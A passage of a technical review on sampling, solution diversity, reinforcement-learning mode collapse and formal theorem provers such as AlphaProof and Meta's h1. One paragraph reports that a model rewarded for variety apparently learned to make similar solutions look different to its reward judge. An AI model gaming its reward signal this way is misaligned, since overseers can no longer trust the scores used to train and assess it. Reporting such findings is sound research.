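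Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that such forecasts depend on the assumed curve. In general, n attempts per problem do not determine pass@k for any k larger than n, even with an unlimited supply of similar problems. They found that the highest failure rate at 1,000 attempts consistent with 16 attempts per problem in the 2024 data was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the model and the test. With 64 attempts, the range was much narrower in some cases. A forecast that coverage will keep rising is therefore partly a guess about problems the model has not solved in any attempt so far.

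Some coverage curves flatten as attempts increase. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, gave a small model up to 13,312 attempts at each problem from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school pupils. Going beyond 1,024 attempts seemed to solve more problems, but when another model checked the reasoning, the extra successes turned out to be guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has probability p = 0.001 of being right, and 693 guesses have about an even chance of including the right answer. Coverage on such a test can therefore rise without any new ideas. Guessing is much less of a problem when Lean has to accept the whole proof.

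Repeated attempts also help only if someone can recognise the correct answer among them. Brown and colleagues reported that the share of MATH problems one model solved in at least one attempt rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Yet the accuracy of the best automatic method for choosing a final answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. One common method picks the most frequent answer, so when the model tends to produce the same wrong answer most often, more attempts make that method more likely to choose it.

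### Why temperature is a poor source of ideas

The 2024 experiments relied only on temperature for variety, but raising it also brings more mistakes. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined this trade-off across 14 models in *Sampling More, Getting Less*. They measured validity as the total probability of acceptable outputs. They measured diversity among the acceptable outputs only, and it is highest when all of them are equally likely. If asked for a random US state, a model that named all fifty equally often would score 1 for diversity, while one that always named the same state would score 1/50.

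Most of their tests asked a model for short stories and similar writing, random digits, or US states. For the stories, they made the model try each possible next token in turn and finish the text, then had a second model score the results. In one test, the story began with "In", and the token that the model ranked 507th turned this into "Inebriated". That story scored 10 out of 10. The 508th token was a Chinese word that made no sense there, and its story scored 5. The story that continued with the 42,273rd token, "cartoons", also scored 10.

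Because of this mixture, the usual cut-offs for removing improbable tokens discard some good tokens or keep some bad ones at any threshold. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a set amount. Min-p keeps tokens with at least a certain fraction of the most probable token's probability.

To see how much variety this loses, Banayeeanzade and colleagues let a model choose its next two tokens only from those that had led to acceptable texts. Variety in meaning was 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among settings that kept at least 80% of outputs acceptable, the best scored 0.33 with top-k, 0.29 with min-p, and 0.25 with top-p or no cut-off. The advantage over top-k is modest, since scores varied by about 0.14 around each average.

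Good ranking would not solve the whole problem, because the probabilities themselves are too uneven. Suppose one good token has a score of 10, nine other good tokens have scores of 5, and 10,000 bad ones have scores of −5. The temperature formula gives these totals:

| Tokens | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite good token | 94.0% | 13.8% |
| Nine other good tokens | 5.7% | 10.2% |
| 10,000 bad tokens | 0.3% | 76.1% |

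Doubling the temperature takes most of the probability away from the most likely token, but the other good tokens gain less than five percentage points. Nearly all the rest goes to the bad tokens, because there are so many of them.

Longer outputs lose more diversity. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove this for a simplified model in which every good token ranks above every bad one, and each token is less probable than the one ranked just above it by a constant factor. If almost every output must be acceptable, diversity is at most about 1/2^m of its maximum, where m is the number of positions with more than one good token. With ten such positions, that is about a thousandth.

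These tests provide little direct evidence about proofs. The model that judged the stories matched human judgments about 81% of the time, and a strange word in a story is a different kind of fault from a false step in a proof. The researchers did examine one programming problem. They found correct and incorrect programs mixed together in the ranking, and a few correct ones had most of the probability.

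Evidence from mathematics is similar. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) reports that raising the temperature did not increase pass@k on problems from the 2024 AIME. Starting at a high temperature and then lowering it did not help either, apparently because the first few tokens had already sent the solution off course. In *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026), raising the temperature by 0.5 cut the share of valid answers by 87 and 91 percentage points in two models. It made no difference in a third, possibly because that model's settings discarded the least probable tokens.

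Varying the temperature may still help somewhat. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) finds that the best temperature differs from question to question and, on average, with difficulty. Wu and colleagues made 1,024 attempts at each of twelve temperatures, plus one attempt at temperature zero, and solved 7.3 percentage points more problems on average than with 1,024 attempts at one temperature. In most of that comparison, using several temperatures meant making about twelve times as many attempts. But in the AIME test with 13,312 attempts, where the totals were nearly equal, using several temperatures still solved 6.7 percentage points more problems.

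The proposed explanation, that some hard problems are solvable only at certain temperatures, is less well supported. In the main example, 2 of 1,024 attempts succeeded at a temperature of 0.7 and none at 0.9. If both temperatures were equally good, two successes would still come from the same temperature half the time.

### How to tell whether two strategies are different

To measure useful variety, researchers have to decide which solutions share a strategy. Lee and colleagues count two correct solutions as different if they use different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently or take a different viewpoint. For example, solving a geometry problem with coordinates would count as different from arguing from the shapes, but merely rearranging the same equations would not. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for the decisive step that gives a solution its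 structure.

One of their problems is to count the different towers of eight cubes that a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. A short solution adds the unused cube to the top of each tower. Every tower then corresponds to exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, so the answer is 9!/(2! × 3! × 4!) = 1,260. Another solution uses a clearly different strategy. It separately counts the towers that leave out a red, blue or green cube, then adds the results, 280, 420 and 560.

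A third solution is harder to classify. It starts with all 3⁸ ways of colouring eight cubes and subtracts those that use too many of some colour. The coders put it in the same group as the second solution because both divide the towers into cases. Other coders could reasonably have called it a new strategy, which would have changed the count.

The two projects report these levels of agreement. Cohen's κ corrects for agreement by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

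| Comparison | Agreement | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of human coders, Yang and colleagues | 93.3% | 0.865 |
| Two AI coders, Yang and colleagues | 85.4% | 0.805 |
| People and the AI coders, where the AI coders agreed, Yang and colleagues | 84.7% | 0.793 |
| Pairs of human annotators, Lee and colleagues | 80% | not reported |
| AI judge and the final human labels, Lee and colleagues | 85% | not reported |

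The highest figure comes from a fairly easy task. The coders' names for strategies were first matched up, and each strategy was then checked to see whether both coders had found it. Lee and colleagues instead asked people directly whether two solutions used the same approach. The AI judge made only two errors on the 64 pairs where the annotators agreed, but its overall score implies that it differed from the final label on 10 of the 16 disputed pairs. Such a judge is useful for comparing large groups of solutions, but much less useful for deciding close cases.

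Measures based on wording are worse at telling approaches apart. In Lee and colleagues' test, rewriting a solution in different notation could make it score as more different from the original than a solution that took a different approach. Two solutions with different approaches can also look alike because both restate the problem and do the same routine setup. An AI judge avoids much of this, but its scores can become less reliable when a model is trained on them. When Lee and colleagues rewarded a model for variety, its variety fell by 18% as scored by the judge that gave the rewards, and by 38% as scored by an independent judge. The model had apparently learned to make similar solutions look different to the first judge.

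Yang and colleagues used their method to compare solutions from four leading models with those people had posted on a mathematics website. The human solutions to 80 competition problems contained 217 strategies. When asked for several strategies per problem, the models produced between 110 and 184 each, although they solved at least 95% of the problems when asked for one solution. The comparison favours the website because it collects many people's ideas, while each model answered once. Together, the four models found 175 of the human strategies and 50 that were not on the website.

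Repeating the request on 20 of the problems produced fewer new strategies each time. The models' combined total rose from 144 strategies to 167 after a second run and 177 after a third. After all three runs, the best single model had found only 39 of the 55 human strategies for those problems.

Both projects counted strategies only among valid solutions. On an open problem, every attempt so far has failed, so we would need to know how much the failed attempts differ. In *LAD* (2026), GPT-4 rates the variety of 16 attempts from 1 to 5, a cruder measure that can include failures. A set in which 14 attempts share an approach gets the lowest score, even if the other two each try something new. For an open problem, a better measure would also record what those two tried, since one of them might contain the strategy that works.

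## Why training narrows the solutions a model gives

Much of the sameness in a model's solutions comes from training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a correct solution earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so a new correct approach earns the same reward as one the model already uses often. Although the reward does not favor any correct approach over another, training usually makes the model use the more common one even more and the others much less.

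### A model with three strategies

Suppose a model attacks a problem with one of three strategies. A and B always give a correct proof, and C never does. Each strategy i has a score z_i and a probability π_i proportional to exp(z_i), as for tokens at temperature 1. (This rule is called a softmax, and π here has nothing to do with circles.) The chance of success is J = π_A + π_B. Training changes each score in proportion to its gradient, which is the rate at which J grows as that score grows. Raising z_A by a tiny amount h increases π_A by about hπ_A(1 − π_A) and reduces π_B by about hπ_Aπ_B, so J grows by

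hπ_A(1 − π_A) − hπ_Aπ_B = hπ_A(1 − J)

The gradient for a correct strategy i is therefore π_i(1 − J), and the gradient for the wrong strategy, C, is −π_C J. The factor 1 − J is the same for A and B, so the score rises faster for the one with the larger π_i, which is the one the model uses more.

Suppose A starts at 30%, B at 10% and C at 60%, and each training step adds twice the gradient to each score. J is 0.4 at first, so A's score rises by 2 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.36 and B's by 2 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.12, while C's falls by 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The new probabilities are the old ones multiplied by e^0.36, e^0.12 and e^−0.48, then rescaled to add up to 1.

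| Training steps | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 10.0% | 60.0% | 3.0 |
| 1 | 47.0% | 12.3% | 40.6% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 64.0% | 12.7% | 23.3% | 5.1 |
| 3 | 74.4% | 11.6% | 14.0% | 6.4 |
| 10 | 89.9% | 6.9% | 3.1% | 13.0 |

B gains a little probability at first because C loses so much. From the third step on, B and C both lose probability to A. After ten steps, the success rate has risen from 40% to 97%, but the model uses B less than it did at the start, even though B is just as correct as A.

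Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same feedback for any number of outcomes and conclude that collapse onto a few of them is unavoidable. They describe the leading outcome's advantage as growing exponentially, but that requires a constant growth rate, and here the factor 1 − J shrinks as the model improves. Once A dominates, the ratio of A to B grows only about tenfold for every hundredfold fall in the failure rate, so the collapse is gradual.

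Chance narrows the solutions further in real training, because the program has to estimate the gradient from a group of attempts instead of calculating it exactly. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, ran a small simulation with three correct outputs. Even when all three started out equally likely, the one that happened to appear more often in the early groups came to dominate. A strategy that becomes rare enough is also absent from most groups. In a group of 16 attempts, a strategy with a probability of 1% appears about 15% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.1% appears less than 2% of the time. When a strategy doesn't appear, it gets no reward, while other strategies become more likely.

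Sampling is also why a model learns nothing from a problem it fails on every attempt. Common training methods compare each attempt's reward with the group's average, and when every attempt fails, all the differences are zero, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

### A penalty for moving away from the starting model

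Developers can add a penalty that grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. Write a_i for the starting probability of strategy i and β for the strength of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise

J − β Σ_i π_i log(π_i/a_i)

The sum is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If r_i is 1 for a correct strategy and 0 for a wrong one, the best possible probabilities are proportional to

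a_i exp(r_i/β)

A and B have the same reward, so both are multiplied by exp(1/β) and their ratio stays at 3 to 1. As β shrinks, C's share goes to zero and the optimum approaches 75% A and 25% B, which is the starting model with its wrong answers removed. At the 97% success rate in the last row of the table, the optimum would use B about 24% of the time instead of 7%.

Dymetman (*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) explains why training tends to miss this optimum. A real model can't set the probability of every text separately, because the same internal numbers affect all of them, so training must choose among imperfect candidates. Dymetman's example has five possible answers, three of them correct. One candidate is right 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. When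 β is below about 0.06, the narrower candidate scores higher, because its extra five percentage points of accuracy outweigh the penalty. Some developers leave out the penalty altogether.

Even if the penalty worked perfectly, a rare strategy would not catch up with an equally rewarded common one. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that lowering β does not change the ratio between two equally rewarded solutions, A and B. If the starting model preferred A to B by a hundred to one, the ideal trained model would prefer it by the same ratio.

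Unequal rewards narrow the solutions more. With β = 0.001, the paper's example of a weak penalty, a difference in reward of 0.01 multiplies the ratio of two answers' probabilities by e^10, or about 22,000. This matters most for training on people's judgements, where answers usually get graded scores. A slight general preference for one style of answer can almost eliminate the others.

### Counting the solutions that training removes

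*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called ModeBench to measure the effect on real models. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) The test has five kinds of artificial problem. For each, a program can check whether an answer is correct and identify which solution it represents, so no judge has to compare approaches.

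In one task, the model must make 18 using 3, 6 and 9 once each. The expressions 3 + 6 + 9 and 6 × 9 / 3 count as different solutions, but swapping the numbers in a product does not make a new one. Another task asks for the steps that solve an equation such as x/2 − 9 = −1. The model can add 9 to both sides and then double them, or double both sides first and then add 18. Both routes give x = 16, but they count as different solutions because their intermediate equations differ.

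The main measure of variety is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem give different solutions. If q_c is the share of correct answers that give solution c, this chance is 1 − Σ q_c². It is 0 if the model always gives the same solution and 1/2 if it divides its answers evenly between two. Unlike the number of distinct solutions in a batch, this measure does not rise just because more of the answers are correct.

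The researchers used three methods to train a 3-billion-parameter model on each of the five tasks, and variety fell in 14 of the 15 cases. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with one of the methods, it did so for as few as 22.

Their remedy, replay, saves one example of each correct solution the model finds and keeps training the model on all the saved examples equally. The table gives the chance that two correct answers from a smaller model, with half a billion parameters, differ when it is trained with and without replay.

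| Task | What counts as a different solution | Known solutions per problem, on average | Ordinary training | With replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour a network so that neighbours differ | A different colouring | 6.3 | 0.3% | 71.1% |
| Reach a target number | A different calculation | 4.5 | 1.7% | 53.8% |
| Write a Python function that finds divisors | A different list of divisors | 229 | 0% | 11.1% |
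| Solve an equation step by step | A different series of equations | 5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| Plan a snack within dietary limits | A different set of ingredients | 18.2 | 0% | 48.4% |

Replay also made the small model more accurate. After ordinary training, it solved 44% of the problems at least once in eight attempts, averaged over the five tasks. Replay raised this to 75%, while 50% more ordinary training made no difference. The extra solutions helped when the researchers later changed a problem, for instance by forbidding an ingredient, because models trained with replay were more likely to still have a valid answer among the eight they had already given.

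The equation task is the most like a proof, since each solution is a series of steps. Replay restored the least variety on this task. Replay can preserve only solutions the model has already found.

Leading commercial models also show little variety on ModeBench. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 of the harder colouring problems eight times each and got all 1,024 answers right, yet two answers to the same problem were identical 95% of the time. Choosing evenly among the valid colourings would have made that figure about 19%. In 512 attempts at each Python problem, it found on average between one and four of the several hundred solutions. Its developer has not released earlier versions for comparison, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this comes from reinforcement learning. Turning off explicit reasoning does not settle the question either, because variety rose in Grok 4.3 and Kimi K3 but fell in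 GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Sameness within and across models

Outside mathematics, the best-known evidence of mode collapse comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They gave each of 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. A program converted each response into numbers representing its meaning, then used them to score the similarity between responses, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's own responses to one request was above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. For example, when asked to advertise a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

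*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) weakens this evidence considerably. Schaeffer and colleagues object that Jiang and colleagues lacked a suitable standard of comparison, because they compared the scores with those of responses to unrelated requests, which have little in common. Among pairs of responses that express different ideas but answer the same request, 20% to 32% still score above 0.8 because they share a subject and a format. The original responses passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Nobody had collected human responses to the same requests, so it is unclear whether people would have been more varied.

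Jiang and colleagues reported that the models' metaphors for time formed two main groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. For the reanalysis, Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors from 15 more recent models. The river appeared in 80.5% of them and the weaver in 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket, and there were many rarer images. The metaphors were still very similar. But if the rarer images appear without special instructions, a different prompt may be enough to produce more of them, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably increased variety.

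Using several models is an easy way to get different attempts at a mathematical problem, so it matters whether the models share the same habits. Models that are similar in style can still tend towards different solutions. On ModeBench, d'Aliberti and colleagues found that answers from two independent models covered more solutions than those from either model alone, because each model concentrated on different ones. This is consistent with the February round of First Proof, in which OpenAI's and Google's systems each solved problems that the other missed.

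### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If training makes a model less likely to try some strategies, the trained model might solve fewer problems than its base model when both get many attempts. Suppose training raises the chance of solving one problem from 5% to 90% per attempt, but lowers the chance of solving another, which needs a rare strategy, from 1% to 0.01%. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model's average success rate is 45% and the base model's is 3%. With 300 attempts at each, the trained model's average is only 51% and the base model's is 98%.

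Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found curves that cross in this way in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version after 128 attempts. The base models also already gave a fair probability to the trained models' solutions. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not give it new kinds of reasoning.

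The mathematics tests checked only final answers, so lucky guesses could have produced the same result. To check this, the researchers read the reasoning on some of the hardest problems. In a set of school word problems, the base model got 25 of these right at least once, and 24 of them had at least one solution with valid reasoning. The trained model also got 25, with valid reasoning for 23. On the 2024 AIME, the numbers were too small to be informative. But the curves also crossed in programming, where a program has to pass a series of tests and guessing almost never works.

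Other researchers have found gains beyond the base model. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites a 2025 project called ProRL, which argued that much longer training can let a model solve some problems that the base model failed on even with extensive sampling. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a model early, before it had studied worked solutions to the same questions, and its success rate rose both with one attempt and with 32. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning merely sharpens a model that has already seen the answers.

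This can't be the whole explanation, because in their mathematics experiments Yue and colleagues also trained base models directly, without first training them on worked solutions, and the curves still crossed. Thirty-two attempts may also be too few to show a crossing.

Cai and colleagues report the largest gain. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered their models' success rate with 256 attempts by half a percentage point on average. They then picked problems that a model solved rarely or never and showed it a stronger model's reasoning on a few of them before continuing with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the success rate was 9.8 points above the base model's. This shows that training can extend what a model can do, but the new ideas probably came from the stronger model. Yue and colleagues also found that learning from a stronger model's solutions can add abilities.

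Recent studies mostly support Yue and colleagues, with some exceptions:

- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got right only after training. Given 64 attempts at each, the untrained model solved all 29. Longer training did produce a modest gain in reasoning, though most of the improvement came from formatting.
- *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a success as new knowledge only if the base model finishes eight attempts at the problem and gets all of them wrong. Even so, it finds that training mostly makes models finish in time and answer more reliably, and seldom lets them solve new problems. The test is generous to training, because a base model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail eight times in a row 43% of the time.

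Part of the dispute is about measurement. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) treats success rates over many attempts as a natural but imperfect measure of what a base model can do. These rates also measure variety poorly. In the example with three strategies, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises from 98% to nearly 100% during training, although strategy B becomes rarer. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) therefore argues that a better score does not prove that a model has kept its range of solutions.

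Whether training adds new abilities or makes old ones more reliable also matters less for long proofs. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.9 almost never completes a 100-step proof. If training raises that probability to 0.99, more than a third of attempts succeed. The base model could already do each step, but in practice it could not prove the theorem. So even if Yue and colleagues are right about short competition problems, reinforcement learning could still have made the long proofs of 2026 possible by making known moves more reliable. That would fit the view that models succeed by using known techniques.

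Most of this evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the base models behind the systems that solved open problems, so outsiders cannot compare those systems with their base models.

### What a million poems suggest about proofs

Training might make an unusual solution rare without removing the model's ability to produce it. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, the largest study to find such hidden variety, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 models write roughly 1.1 million English poems on 248 subjects in 15 forms, including sonnets and haiku.

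The poems were very repetitive. Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the Ministral models began about one poem in six with "In twilight's hush". Each model also used between 9,817 and 20,077 different rhyming pairs of words, but most of them rarely. The most common 1% of pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of all rhymes, depending on the model. The figure was 12% in a collection of published human poems, but the comparison is loose because the collection has only 1,442 poems and a different mix of subjects and forms. The models also differed in the words they repeated. Google's Gemma models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, and no other model used it in more than 2%.

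Matthews and Hamilton conclude that the models are "lazy", since they can write varied poems but usually don't. They found that fully trained models still produce rare words and rhymes, but they did not test the base models, so their evidence does not show that training made these rare. Each model also wrote roughly one poem for each of 70,680 different prompts, so much of the variety may have come from changes in the prompts' subject, form and wording. A mathematician who asks for a thousand proofs of one theorem does not give the model that variation.

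An unusual rhyme is also easier to produce than an unusual proof, because it takes only two words and a weak one doesn't ruin the poem. An unusual proof strategy has to work over hundreds of steps, and the model may have had little practice using it. But when GPT-5.6 Sol attempted each ModeBench problem 512 times, most of the known solutions to some kinds of problem never appeared, even though each was short and easy to check.

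There is some evidence of hidden variety in mathematics too. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, models asked for several strategies per competition problem found more than one on average, but those problems had known solutions, which may have been in the training data. To find out whether training has hidden a strategy or removed it, researchers could name the strategy in the prompt and see whether the model can complete the proof. If it can, the strategy was only hidden. This test is difficult to apply to an open problem because nobody yet knows which strategy to name.

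## What formal theorem provers show about search and variety

Theorem provers make it easier to see how much variety matters. They write proofs that a proof assistant such as Lean checks, so a lucky guess at the final answer earns no credit, and their logs record the step where each attempt failed.

### From a goal to an accepted proof

A prover starts with a goal, the statement it still has to prove. Here is an unfinished Lean version of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, with "sorry" marking the gaps:

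```
theorem exists_infinite_primes (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Prime p := by
  let p := minFac (n ! + 1)
  refine ⟨p, ?_, ?_⟩
  · sorry   -- show that n ≤ p
  · sorry   -- show that p is prime
```

The line beginning "let" is a tactic that gives the name p to the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. Lean runs it and returns the new state of the proof. The next tactic supplies p as the required prime, which splits the goal in two. To show that p is prime, the prover might cite minFac_prime, a theorem in the Mathlib library. Lean rejects this at first because the theorem doesn't apply to 1, and the error message shows the missing condition, n! + 1 ≠ 1. The prover can prove that condition as a separate lemma and try again. Once Lean accepts the whole proof, developers can use it as training data.

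Provers differ in how much they write before Lean checks it. The best-known one that works step by step is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025). Its neural network takes the current state of the proof, suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need. A search program tries these tactics, building a tree of possible continuations. It mostly explores the branches with the best estimates, but can return to any earlier state.

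AlphaProof first learned from ordinary text and code, then from about 300,000 steps in human-written Mathlib proofs. After that it learned mainly from its own attempts to prove or disprove some 80 million Lean statements, which a language model had translated from about a million problems. Even a bad translation was useful practice, since AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove it. By the end of training, it could solve about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, excluding geometry, with only 300 search steps per problem. Earlier versions could not reach that rate even with vastly more search. At the 2024 IMO it solved three problems, each in two to three days, and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

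Other provers write a whole proof at once. The simplest start over whenever Lean rejects a proof, but the strongest now keep the file and repair it. A well-documented example is Meta's h1 (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026). It lets a general-purpose language model edit a Lean file, and Lean returns errors and unfinished goals after every edit. The model can also search Mathlib and test fragments of a proof. It periodically summarizes its findings, then continues with the same file. The program doesn't prescribe how to plan the proof or when to split it into lemmas.

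Repair makes a large difference. Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with a simpler program that made one round of tool calls and then rewrote the entire proof after each round of feedback. With the same language model and a limit of $20 per problem, h1 solved 69 of 100 university competition problems and the simpler one solved 18. Some of the gap had nothing to do with mathematics, because 42% of the simpler program's failed compilations were caused by an invalid library import.

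A comparison on open problems suggests that the language model matters more than the search around it. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran AlphaProof's successor, AlphaProof Nexus, on 353 open problems from Erdős's collection. The full system, which solved nine of them, had a large language model write partial proofs, ranked them against one another, and called AlphaProof to fill small gaps. A basic version, in which the language model alternated between writing and checking, later solved the same nine, though the full system was two to five times cheaper on two of them. AlphaProof's tree search alone solved none of the nine, and neither did the basic version with smaller language models. The comparison covers only problems that the full system had already solved, so it can't show what other designs might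 have solved among the rest.

### Current scores

PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from an American undergraduate competition, was a hard test until recently. In January 2026, the best system listed in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) had solved 668 problems, while GPT-5, limited to ten rounds of tool use, had solved 28. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained for Lean, had solved 47 with 1,024 attempts per problem. By the end of September, several systems had solved all 672, according to *Numina Fuse* (2026).

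Harder tests still leave room for improvement. These are h1's results with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from a single run per problem:

| Problems | Solved |
|---|---|
| 2026 IMO | 6 of 6 |
| FATE-X, algebra at or above the level of a PhD qualifying exam | 90 of 100 |
| FC100-solved, research conjectures with known solutions | 78 of 100 |
| FormalQualBench, theorems at the level of a PhD qualifying exam | 14 of 23 |
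| Selected open problems from the Formal Conjectures collection | 8 of 236 |

The first four scores matched or beat every result published by 27 August. The models may have seen solutions to some of the older problems in training, though the 2026 IMO came too late for that. The eight open problems include three conjectures about integer sequences and a variant of one of Erdős's questions.

Moalla and colleagues also tested whether it is better to continue one attempt or start several. On five open Erdős problems, a single h1 attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time for an average of $138, including the cost of failures. Three separate attempts needed $202 to do at least as well, though repeated attempts reached higher success rates with larger budgets. One advantage of a long attempt over independent ones is that the model can see why one approach failed before it chooses the next. The researchers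 did not count how many different approaches the model tried.

### What checking adds to a search

Automatic checking lets a system test many wrong ideas without a mathematician having to read them. At the 2024 IMO, four problems required an answer as well as a proof. Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, generated hundreds of possible answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. But a checker can find a good idea among thousands of bad ones only if one of the attempts contains it, and the right answers were available here only because Gemini had generated them.

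Training on accepted proofs can change what the prover tries. For its hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on the ones it solved. This raised its success rate on a test set of Putnam problems from 39% with search alone to 56%, but used about a thousand times as much computing. Each tenfold increase in computing added about 5.6 percentage points with the extra training, compared with about 4.5 from earlier increases in search alone. The variants may have taught AlphaProof new strategies, but these figures alone don't show that.

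The reward can also push a prover towards routine methods. AlphaProof loses one point for every tactic it applies, so training favours short proofs. If it proves an inequality with a single call to nlinarith, a tactic that automatically searches for such proofs, it loses one point, whereas a six-tactic proof that shows why the inequality holds loses it six. Even without this penalty, rewarding any accepted proof tends to strengthen whichever method the prover already uses most.

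A short list of tactics can produce a complicated proof. In *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?*, Nikolaou (2026) examined a Lean proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. Its source is 164 tokens long, but written out in full and simplified, the proof has 12,836 parts, most of them generated by the tactic nlinarith. Nikolaou notes that we can't tell from a rising success rate whether training has taught a prover new strategies or only to rely more on such tactics. Reinforcement learning on Lean proofs can also reduce variety, according to *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025).

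### An experiment with fixed openings

The most direct test of this loss of variety is *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (Burton, 2026). Burton ran DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, on the 244 test theorems of miniF2F, a collection of mostly school-level problems. The model wrote each proof in one go at a temperature of 0.6 and got no error messages.

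In the ordinary condition, every attempt used the same prompt and only the random choices varied. In the other condition, Burton cycled through 15 proof openings, called skeletons. One was blank, and the rest were common tactics such as simp, which simplifies a goal, or intro, which introduces a variable or an assumption. After all 15, the cycle repeated with a plain-language hint added above the theorem.

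| Attempts per theorem | Solved by ordinary sampling | Solved with skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 38 | 55 |
| 32 | 42 | 58 |
| 64 | 42 | 60 |

Doubling the ordinary attempts from 32 to 64 solved no additional theorems, and 64 ordinary attempts solved fewer than 16 with skeletons. Burton then tested other changes to the prompt, with 16 attempts each, to see whether any change would help. With reworded instructions, the model again solved 38 theorems. Adding irrelevant comments, such as "approach alpha", lowered the total to 25, while adding hints that suggested a tactic in ordinary language raised it to 48. Both the hints and the irrelevant text were Lean comments, so their content evidently mattered.

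Burton also counted the first tactic in each of the ordinary attempts. On 120 of the 244 theorems, the model always began with the same one. This slightly overstates the sameness, because the search stopped as soon as it found a proof, so some of the solved theorems had very few attempts. But only 42 theorems were solved, so on at least 78 of the 120, the model began all 64 failed attempts in the same way. The first tactic is a crude sign of strategy, though, because the most common one, "have", introduces an intermediate claim, and almost any argument can start like that.

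The gain from skeletons is fairly convincing for this model. In the main comparison, with 16 attempts, the model used skeletons to solve 20 theorems that it missed with ordinary sampling, but it lost three that ordinary sampling had solved. Two repetitions with different random choices gave smaller gains of 9 and 11 theorems. The plateau is much less certain because it comes from one run. Going from 16 to 32 attempts added only four theorems. If the expected gain from doubling again to 64 were three, there would still be about a 5% chance of gaining none.

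Other details limit what the study shows:

- Of the net gain of 17 theorems, 15 were on problems that other provers usually solved without help. The skeletons let this model catch up on easy problems, but it solved nothing that had been beyond every other prover tested.
- A single attempt with a hint and no fixed opening accounted for 8 of the 20 newly solved theorems. The 14 tactic openings together accounted for 12.
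- The ordinary scores were unusually low. In 2025 the developers of another model, Goedel-Prover, reported that DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL solved 50% of these theorems in 32 attempts, compared with 17% here. The skeletons may partly have made up for a prompt that suited the model badly.

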